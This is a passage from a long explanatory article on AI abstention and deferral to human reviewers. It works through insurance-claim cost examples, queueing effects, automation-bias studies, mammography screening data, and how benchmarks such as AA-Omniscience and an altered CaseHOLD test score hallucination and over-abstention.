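| Reviewer's accuracy on the 200 claims | Reviewer's errors | B's total cost | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 500 | 500 cheaper |
| 90% | 20 | 700 | 300 cheaper |
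| 75% | 50 | 1,000 | The same |
| 65% | 70 | 1,200 | 200 more expensive |

If the reviewer is right less than 75% of the time, the insurer would do better with A. B's candidate answers were right on 65% of these claims, so the reviewer has to be 10 percentage points more accurate than B to cover the cost of the reviews.

The reviewer's accuracy also affects the threshold. Suppose a review costs c, a wrong answer costs w, and the reviewer is right with probability a. Abstaining then costs c + (1 − a)w on average, so under Chow's rule the system should answer when its confidence is above a − c/w. If a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, that threshold is 90% with a perfect reviewer, but only 80% with one who is right 90% of the time.

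The 75% break-even point applies to the 200 claims as a single batch, but the insurer could send only some of them. Suppose the claims fall into four groups of 50, and B's candidate answers are more accurate in some groups than in others.

| B's accuracy on the group | Cost if B answers | Saving with a 90% reviewer | Saving with a 75% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 150 | 75 |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 25 |
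| 70% | 150 | 50 | −25 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | −75 |

With the 75% reviewer, deferring all four groups saves nothing, but deferring only the first two saves 100, so a mediocre reviewer can still be worth using on the claims the software handles worst.

These figures leave out delay. With a reviewer who is 90% accurate, B is 300 cheaper than A, or 1.5 per deferred claim. If deferred claims typically take six days to resolve, as the hail claim did, B loses its advantage once each day of delay costs more than 0.25 per claim, a fortieth of the cost of an error. The customer bears most of the cost of delay, so an insurer that counts only its own spending will probably miss it.

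### When the reviewers are busy

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams that check the work of AI systems. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, m is the average time per task, and v is a measure of how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean).

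Suppose one reviewer spends 20 minutes on an average claim, and so can handle 24 in an eight-hour day, and v is 1.

| Capacity in use | Claims per day | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 19.2 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 21.6 | 3 hours |
| 95% | 22.8 | 6 hours 20 minutes |

Fewer than four extra claims a day raise the reviewers' load from 80% to 95%, but they make the average wait almost five times as long. At 100% the queue grows without limit. A slightly higher confidence threshold can therefore make waits much longer if the reviewers are already busy. Waits also grow when review times vary more. If most claims need a quick phone call but a few need a surveyor, v might be 4, and every wait in the table would be two and a half times as long.

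Long queues may also make reviewers less careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a backlog does best to check fewer of the AI system's drafts and to spend less time on each, because every extra minute delays all the other tasks. This is a mathematical result about an ideal reviewer, but if it holds in practice, a falls as ρ rises, and the two costs can't be estimated separately. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which also models cases going to a human team, assumes that people's work is perfect however long the queue, and suggests fatigue as a topic for later research.

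A system can defer less when cases are queuing for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best threshold for a language model that shares its work with human experts. The threshold is 1 − M/w, where M is the cost of the review plus the cost of all the extra waiting that the deferral causes. Suppose the insurer's reviewer clears one claim an hour, each hour's wait costs 0.1, and this is the last claim of the day. With b claims already waiting, M is 1 + 0.1b, so the threshold is 90% if nobody is waiting and 70% if 20 claims are. Earlier in the day it should be lower still, because deferring the claim would also delay claims that arrive later.

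Saketos and colleagues' system can learn how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence only from deferred cases, because nobody checks the other answers. If its early estimate for some level is too high, it may stop deferring there and never get the reviews needed to correct the estimate. The method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the experts' queue into account made no difference when they dealt with each question before the next one arrived, but it mattered a lot when they were slower.

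### Learning to defer

A single figure for the reviewer's accuracy hides the fact that people are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system to take this into account, which they called *learning to defer*. For each case, let s be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. Let Y be the correct answer, M the model's answer and D the reviewer's answer, with ℓ as the loss. Training minimises the sum over all cases of

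(1 − s) ℓ(Y, M) + s ℓ(Y, D)

The usual loss for training a reject option has the same first term, but replaces ℓ(Y, D) with a fixed penalty for each abstention. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the reviewer has the same loss on every case, as a perfect reviewer would. Otherwise the methods can lead to opposite decisions. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that has no pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The model should also defer cases it is fairly confident about if the doctor is especially good at them.

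The method needs records of what reviewers decided, and many later versions need every reviewer's decision on every training case. Few companies have such data. The basic method also doesn't account for workload, so if one fraud analyst were better than the model and all the other analysts, the system would send that analyst every case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address both problems. They train one model to classify cases and another to predict how likely each analyst is to be right, using only one analyst's decision per case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, minimising the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining the models. In simulations of fraud review with teams of nine analysts, the method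 reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The analysts were synthetic, because large datasets with several people's decisions are scarce and expensive to produce, so it is unclear how much a real team would gain.

Alves and colleagues also argue against Madras and colleagues' approach of training the classifier and the rejector together. Joint training lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep, so if several analysts are off sick, it has to answer the cases it learned least about. Training the two separately is probably safer for an insurer whose staffing varies. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) adds that most methods with workload limits learn from past records and do not update as the reviewers work.

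### Cost-aware deferral on the Columbia River

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests how well cost-based deferral works when the reviewer makes mistakes and the data change. The classifier uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. The assumed costs are 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review.

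Let r be the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, and q the probability that the day is warm. The system defers when

r × (cost of that error) > 1 + (1 − a)(100q + 3(1 − q))

The left side is the expected cost of letting the answer stand, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. With a perfect reviewer, the system defers an answer of "cool" if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but an answer of "warm" only if it has more than a 33% chance.

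With costs this unequal, the deferred cases are not especially difficult. The classifier was right on 93.05% of the days it deferred, slightly more than its 92.7% overall, because the rule sends so many probably correct "cool" answers for checking. A reviewer therefore has to be right more than 93.05% of the time to raise accuracy. Simulated reviewers confirmed this. With 90% accuracy they lowered the system's accuracy to 91.3%, and with 95% they raised it to 93.6%. (A less accurate reviewer could still reduce costs by catching some of the missed warm days.)

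Yu and colleagues compared several ways of estimating r. The table assumes a perfect reviewer.

| Method | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | About 2.6 |
| Classifier alone, answering "warm" more readily | 0% | 0.596 |
| Risk model with six kinds of signal | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's confidence | 31% | 0.416 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1 |

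Most of the saving comes from the second row, which involves no reviewer. An organisation that compares a deferral system only with the unadjusted classifier will overestimate what its reviewers contribute.

The risk model was slightly better than confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it cost more. It had to estimate whether each "cool" answer had more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and its training data covered only 1,195 days, about 8% of them with errors. That seems too little data to place such a low threshold accurately.

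The result reversed when calibration failed. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, Chow's rule cost 1.478 a day and the risk model 0.566. The risk model had the lower cost on six of 13 ordinary classifiers. But recalibrating the confidence scores alone, separately for "warm" and "cool" answers, worked about as well as using all six signals. An insurer should probably try recalibration before building a separate risk model.

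Yu and colleagues then applied the Columbia River system to ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The system checked whether each day's measurements resembled the training data, and it flagged every day at every station for review. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this method had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. Sending everything to review is a sensible way to fail, but it leaves every decision to the reviewer. The check detected that the rivers differed from the training data, but it did not identify which days most needed review. When reviewers could take only half the days and were right 95% of the time, the cost was 1.773, about 5% less than with no review.

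Yu and colleagues also prove that reviews have diminishing returns. If staff can review only k cases, the best choice is the k cases with the largest expected savings, so each extra review saves no more than the one before. With the insurer's four groups of claims and a 90% reviewer, the first 50 reviews save 150, the next 50 save 100, the next 50 save 50, and the last 50 save nothing. The curve of cost against review budget therefore flattens, and an insurer can stop hiring reviewers before it has covered every uncertain claim. This assumes the system ranks the savings correctly, but on the river data no method ranked them best at every review rate.

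### Studies that assume a perfect reviewer

Saketos and colleagues treat experts as always right. Singh and colleagues tested systems on 15 datasets, and their main formula also counts only the cost of the review itself, not the cost of reviewers' mistakes. Their lowest average cost, 0.021 per case, comes from a system that sends 71.9% of cases to people. An average that low is possible only if reviews are almost free. When a review costs half as much as a false alarm, the average cost is 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a system that always answers. Singh and colleagues also tested imperfect reviewers and found that deferral saved money only when the reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

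Yu and colleagues simulated systems that wrongly assume a perfect reviewer. When the reviewer was right 70% of the time, the river system cost 1.994 a day. When the system was given the reviewer's accuracy, the cost fell to 1.563, mostly because it deferred less. Having the classifier answer "warm" more readily, with no reviewer, cost far less, at 0.596.

Reviewers can easily be this inaccurate on deferred cases, even if they are good on average. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) tested experts on contract questions that an AI model had got wrong. Their F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was only 34.2%, far below what people scored working alone in an earlier test. The model got 11.3% of the questions wrong, so even a system that deferred exactly those questions to these experts would score about 92.6%, not 100%. The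 study was small, and some of the reference answers may have been wrong. But an insurer that measures its reviewers on ordinary claims could badly overestimate their accuracy on deferred ones.

### Did the deferral cause the improvement?

If the insurer's decisions improve after it introduces B, the cause may be the reviewers or easier claims. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat deferral like a medical treatment and compare the result on each deferred case with what would have happened without deferral.

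Deferral's effect on accuracy is simple to calculate if the log contains the machine's answers to the deferred cases. It is the reviewers' accuracy on those cases minus the machine's. If the insurer's reviewers are 90% accurate, they get 180 of the 200 deferred claims right. B's candidate answers would have got 130 right, so deferral raises accuracy on these claims by 25 percentage points. Accuracy over all 1,000 claims rises by only 5 points, from 90% to 95%, because B deferred a fifth of them.

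Palomba and colleagues point out that researchers usually report only the smaller figure, which can hide large differences in efficiency. Another system could gain the same 5 points overall by deferring half the claims and gaining 10 points on those, but it would need two and a half times as many reviews.

If the machine's answers to deferred cases are missing, we can estimate the effect of deferring them only near the threshold. Suppose the reviewers are right on 91% of claims where B's confidence is just below 0.9, and B is right on 88% of those just above. The claims on either side should be nearly identical, so the 3-point gap estimates the effect of deferring a claim at the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that neither the reviewers' accuracy nor the machine's would jump at the threshold for some other reason, and it can't estimate the effect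 of deferring the hail claim at 0.62. Unlike Choe and colleagues' method, it works with a fixed threshold. It also suits a hospital that has introduced a machine to take over some of its doctors' cases, since nobody knows how the doctors would have decided those cases.

A local estimate can also help with setting the threshold. If it is positive, people do better than the machine at the margin, and deferring slightly more would raise accuracy. If it is negative, the system is already deferring too much. (This ignores the cost of the reviews.)

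Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones. For the most accurate system on each, the effects of deferring varied widely:

- On posts that might contain hate speech, deferring a tenth of the cases raised accuracy on them by 29.5 points, while deferring everything raised it by only 1.9.
- On everyday photographs, the figures were similar, at 26.5 and 1.9 points.
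- On chest X-rays, deferring a fifth of the cases raised accuracy on them by 20.9 points, although the benefit was clear only for male patients.
- On pictures of galaxies, deferring more than 30% of cases made accuracy worse, and deferring 10% or 20% had no clear effect.

Most of the local estimates on real data were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction, partly because few test cases fell near the threshold. The insurer therefore has another reason to log the candidate answers.

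The framework assumes that deferring one case doesn't change how people decide another. The human answers in these datasets also came from people who labelled the cases without a deferral system. Experiments with people who do receive deferred cases suggest that they may behave differently.

### How people handle deferred cases

In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues asked people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Some phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated assistant suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another wrong suggestions and a third none.

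Among the 108 people with valid responses, accuracy on the ambiguous phrases was 76% with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. The 7-point difference between correct suggestions and none could have been due to chance, unlike the 27-point drop from none to wrong ones. About half of those who saw suggestions for these phrases said the suggestions had not influenced them, even in the group that saw wrong ones. People rated all three assistants about equally competent and trustworthy, so abstaining did not noticeably lower their opinion of the system.

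These results give a rough rule for when to withhold a suggestion. If a real system's suggestions were right with probability p, people's accuracy would be about 76p + 42(1 − p) per cent. This exceeds 69% only when p is above about 79%. B's candidate answers were right on 65% of the claims it withheld, so by this rule its reviewers would do better without seeing them. Perhaps the log should store these answers but the reviewer's screen shouldn't show them.

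*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) also favours hiding the model's answer, but found that telling people about the deferral helped. On wildlife-camera images that a model had deferred, people were right 61.9% of the time when told only about the deferral, and 58.4% when told nothing about the model.

A larger experiment with clinicians was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of severe breathing difficulty. The condition can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment, and an AI model made a prediction about each cause. For one group, the system withheld the predictions likely to be harmful and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the predictions withheld from that group, nearly all of which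 were wrong.

| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their normal level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The causes that the model displayed may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others, so training might help.

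Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change from the baseline, but not why only one kind of error remained high. The result matters because most simulations assume that people treat a deferred case as they would have without an AI system. If a reviewer misses more fraud after seeing "cannot conclude", the extra missed fraud is also a harm caused by the deferral.

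A system can also send guidance along with the case it passes on. In a pilot study, *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) found that every participant became more accurate when a language model's guidance accompanied the deferred cases. When participants changed their minds after seeing the guidance, they tended to end up with the right answer, even in cases where the model was wrong. Participants in the laptop-and-jacket experiment saw only a label, which they could only accept or reject. Guidance may give people something to check, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

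The mix of deferred cases can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that deferral systems tend to send people a disproportionate share of the types of case that were rare in the training data. They asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. People who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who received a balanced mix. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a long run of identical answers makes people doubt themselves, as it does in a multiple-choice exam. If so, a reviewer whose deferred claims nearly all deserve payment may start to doubt their own decisions and deny some valid claims. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might prevent this, but that would need testing.

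### Reading times in breast screening

Field data on the cost of review come from German breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each set of images. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as a growing strain on radiology services because of a worldwide shortage of radiologists. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed that software decide the examinations it is certain about and refer the rest.

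Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a cautious version of this at 12 sites, covering 461,818 women. The software labelled an examination "normal" if it looked highly unsuspicious, warned radiologists who were about to dismiss one that looked highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified. Radiologists still read every examination. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when they used it. But they chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

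The median reading time was 16 seconds for "normal" examinations, 30 for unclassified ones and 99 for those that triggered a warning. The averages were higher, at 39 seconds for "normal" examinations and 67 for all the others. About 59% of the examinations read with the software were "normal", so the overall average was about 50 seconds. Automating the "normal" examinations would remove 59% of the examinations but only about 46% of the reading time, and the remaining examinations would take a third longer on average than the full set did. An insurer that estimates c from its average claim is likely to set it too low, because the claims that B defers are probably the slow ones.

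Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. The software's users would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found in "normal" examinations, but its warnings had led to 204 diagnoses. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, although they would no longer see the easy ones in between.

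## What separate counting shows about language models

Software that reads mammograms chooses from a short list of labels, so its abstentions are easy to count. Language models reply in prose, and most of the best-known tests report only the share of questions the model answers correctly.

### A test that subtracts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counts right, wrong and missing answers separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. Every question has an answer, so a model has reason to abstain only if it lacks the knowledge to answer.

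The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. The error penalty is therefore 1, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. The insurer's System A would score 80 and System B 74.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines as

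hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right. The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate differs from both the share of all questions the model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are wrong.

System A's hallucination rate is 100% (100 out of 100), although it is right on nine claims in ten. Any system that never abstains and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100%, even if it makes only one mistake in a million. B's rate is 13% (30 out of 230). If B correctly answered 100 of the claims it now leaves undecided, it would still make 30 mistakes, but its rate would rise to 23% (30 out of 130).

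### The latest results

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. Some of the new questions are public, but 86 models scored almost the same on those as on the private ones, so there is little sign that developers had trained on the public questions.

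In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, first for both score (67) and accuracy (79%). The score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and answered the other 9% partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21).

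Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by the much smaller LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Neither Gemini model was in the top three for score, so neither can have scored above 64. Given their 4% hallucination rate, their accuracy was at most 66%.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If it were 9 points instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29, worse than a program that always abstained. Gemini 4 Argon would stay above zero as long as it got at least 30% of the questions right.

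When the original test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best score was 4.8 and that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By September 2026 the best score was 44. Most of that rise seems to come from models knowing more. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro led early in 2026 with 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it got about 40% of the questions wrong. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind the leader, with 67% right and about 24% wrong. Its share of right answers was 13 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, while the share that was neither right nor wrong was only slightly higher, at about 9% compared with 6%.

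### A 1% hallucination rate and almost no right answers

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test, at 1%. It is tiny by current standards, with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In May, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of −1 and explained that it declined to answer the vast majority of questions (*OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model*, 2026).

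Assuming the score did not change between May and September, a rate of 1% and a score of −1 together mean that the model answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, or fewer than 60 out of 6,000. The negative score also means that it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked OpenBMB, the model's developer, whether the 1% was a mistake, since it was better than the rates of much larger models. OpenBMB replied that a small model can do well on this measure by often declining to answer, and that the rate should be read alongside the answer rate and accuracy.

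Artificial Analysis called abstaining "the more honest posture", which is fair. Other models about the size of MiniCPM5-1B scored between −70 and −89 because they answered most questions and got nearly all of them wrong. MiniCPM5-1B is less likely than they are to mislead someone, but no more useful as a source of facts.

Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The table compares it with three other models. Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones, and the last column excludes partial answers.

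| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (original test) | 16% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| MiniCPM5-2B (original test) | 8% | 20% | 22% | 72% |
| MiniCPM5-1B (original test) | Under 1% | About 1% | 1% | Over 50% |

MiniCPM5-2B has a much lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2, but someone who acted on its answers would be wrong 72% of the time, compared with 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. The last column is selective risk, which is probably what most readers think "hallucination rate" means.

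### How the rate counts towards an overall ranking

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. Early in 2026 each made up 6.25%, so the index now gives more weight to knowledge and slightly less to avoiding hallucinations.

The earlier weights helped MiniCPM5-1B. It scored 17.9 on the overall index in May, and about 6 of those points, roughly a third, must have come from its non-hallucination rate, which rewarded it for not answering. Under the current weights, it would get about 5 points from AA-Omniscience and Qwen3.5 9B would get about 2.5, although Qwen3.5 9B gave at least 16 times as many right answers.

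Combining the two measures can also slightly lower a top model's score when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.14 for non-hallucination, a total of 10.04. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously left unanswered, its accuracy points would rise to 8.0. Wrong answers would then make up 12 of every 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 12 of every 21, so its non-hallucination points would fall to 2.0 and its total to 10.0.

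Measuring wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this problem, because an additional right answer could never raise that share. The main AA-Omniscience score already works this way.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A model can improve on AA-Omniscience by learning more facts, but it can't fill in the missing date in a burst-pipe claim that way. *AbstentionBench* tests cases like the claim. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information.

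In a 2025 test of 20 leading models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason improves their results on hard problems, but it made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on.

Language models may fail to abstain because their replies don't reflect the flaws they detect in a question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that reasoning models answer even when they have detected that a problem has no solution. If this holds, models already have at least some ability to detect flawed questions, and training has to connect that ability to their replies.

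The 2026 models in the UtilityBench and hospital tests varied widely, and even the more cautious ones answered some questions they should have left unanswered. Those tests compared finished models, so they don't show whether reasoning training still makes models worse at abstaining, as *AbstentionBench* found.

### When the right holding is missing

American judges often cite an earlier case and summarise its holding, the legal point it decided, in brackets. The CaseHOLD dataset removes the summary, and the task is to pick the right holding from five options. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) changed the test so that the right holding was sometimes missing from the options.

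For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Every passage also had a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was right. The replacements were about as similar to the right holding as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options, so they shouldn't have stood out.

Demir tested six models that generate text and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option. When the right holding was missing, each of the ten picked a wrong one in 30.1% to 85.6% of cases. The table shows six of the ten models. The wrong-pick rate measures over-commitment, and the last column gives the over-abstention rate.

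| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

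pplx-decider and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same accuracy on the original test, where the right holding is always listed. When the right holding could be missing, pplx-decider picked a wrong one about one and a half times as often as Gemini.

A low wrong-pick rate can mislead in the same way as a low hallucination rate. Before Demir trained it for the task, Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the lowest wrong-pick rate in the study, 21.8%, but it also chose "none" for 58.1% of the passages that had a correct holding.

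Long chains of reasoning probably don't explain the wrong picks. Demir ran the text models at their lowest reasoning settings above none, and GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest wrong-pick rate, has no reasoning setting.

### A curve against a single point

A lawyer who uses a decision model can choose how much probability the "none" option needs before the system abstains. Each threshold gives a different balance between the two mistakes, so the model has a curve of operating points. The text models returned only the letter of an option, so each has a single point.

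Comparing the models' default answers mixes ability with caution. Jev picked wrong holdings far less often than pplx-decider because it chose "none" more often, but it was worse at telling passages with the right holding from those without it. Given one random passage of each kind, pplx-decider gave "none" a higher probability for the passage without the right holding 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Jev.

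At its default threshold, pplx-decider correctly abstained on 43.5% of the passages with no right holding and wrongly abstained on 1.8% of the others. When Demir moved the threshold so that it wrongly abstained on 4.2%, it correctly abstained on 57.7%. The change added about 240 correct abstentions and about 90 unnecessary ones.

A fair comparison holds one error rate equal between models and compares the other. At the same over-abstention rate as each text model, pplx-decider and d1-ultra recognised more of the missing holdings than five of the six text models. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which recognised 62.2% at an over-abstention rate of 4.2%, more than any of the four decision models. An adjustable threshold lets a law firm choose its own balance between the two errors, but a model with a single fixed balance can still perform better.

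The single point also results partly from how Demir asked the question. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna gave its confidence as well as an answer, which makes it possible to set a threshold. Its confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, averaging 91% on the wrong holdings it picked. Even so, rejecting every answer with confidence below 90% reduced its wrong picks to about the level Demir got by letting a decision model veto answers. Setting such a threshold requires cases with known answers, but so does using a decision model.

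Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, and unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The two changes are nearly the same size, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review. That seems very likely for lawyers, whom courts have sanctioned for such citations. But Demir's count leaves out reviews of passages that had no right holding. These also take a lawyer's time, so the break-even point could be higher.

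### How much depends on the prompt

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains, as the "I abstain" line did in Moon's experiments. Abstention rates can also differ greatly between models given the same instructions. With a stated threshold of 75%, versions of OLMo 3, a small open model, abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, while versions of Tulu 3, another small open model, abstained on 5% to 6%.

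Training doesn't necessarily make abstention robust either. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds, but adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. All these models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

Demir used one prompt for each type of model and listed "none" among the options. In earlier experiments, models abstained more when offered an "Unknown" option, so Demir's models would probably have picked wrong holdings even more often without the "none" option. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a supporting case doesn't usually offer that option.

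### How much depends on the grader

Counting abstentions separately also requires deciding which replies are abstentions. Demir avoided this problem by making the models return only the letter of an option, or "NONE". In AA-Omniscience and *AbstentionBench*, models reply freely and a second language model labels the replies.

Moon measured how reliable such labels are. A person and a separate AI model each labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them, and Moon settled their disagreements. Three automatic graders labelled the same replies.

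| Grader | Agreement with the final labels | Replies labelled differently |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, a language model | 97.1% | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, a language model | 95.4% | 11 |
| Fixed rules, with no language model | 83.8% | 39 |

The fixed rules count a response as an abstention only if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know". If the phrase comes later, after some background, they count the response as an answer. Replacing the main grader with these rules changed the outcome of two of Moon's planned tests, including the test of whether models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold.

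If a grader mistook one abstention in a hundred for a wrong answer, a model that abstained on every question would get a hallucination rate of 1%, the same as MiniCPM5-1B. Differences of a few points between the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience could therefore come partly from grading errors. Artificial Analysis has changed its grader at least twice, most recently in August 2026, which also makes small changes in these rates over time hard to interpret.

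Partial answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not as wrong answers, so a vague or half-right reply lowers the rate as much as "I don't know" does. Yet a half-right answer about what an insurance policy covers could do as much damage as a wrong one.

### How much depends on search

Models take AA-Omniscience without search or other tools, so the results show how they behave when they have to rely on memory. A chatbot that can look things up should get many more of the questions right. The results are weak evidence of whether that chatbot would abstain when its search found nothing useful.

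Commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in an evaluation Demir cites. In another study, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. The two studies didn't test the same systems under the same conditions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps.

Even if a search confirms that a case exists, the model may misread it. Of the 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI hallucinations, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.

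Demir's altered test resembles what happens when a model's search fails and returns several plausible passages, none of which supports the claim. An insurer can test its own chatbot the same way by removing the relevant policy clause from the documents the chatbot searches and counting how often it still answers.

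## Who is left without a decision, and how abstention can be abused

The insurer's totals for System B don't show whose claims it left undecided. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 claims came from established customers and 200 from people who had recently moved to the country and had short records. B applies the same threshold of 0.9 to everyone. We can compare it with System A, which uses the same predictor but always answers.

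| | Established customers (800) | Newcomers (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A's error rate | 7.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Claims B answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| B's coverage | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| B's wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| B's selective risk | 1.7% | 22.5% | 3.75% |

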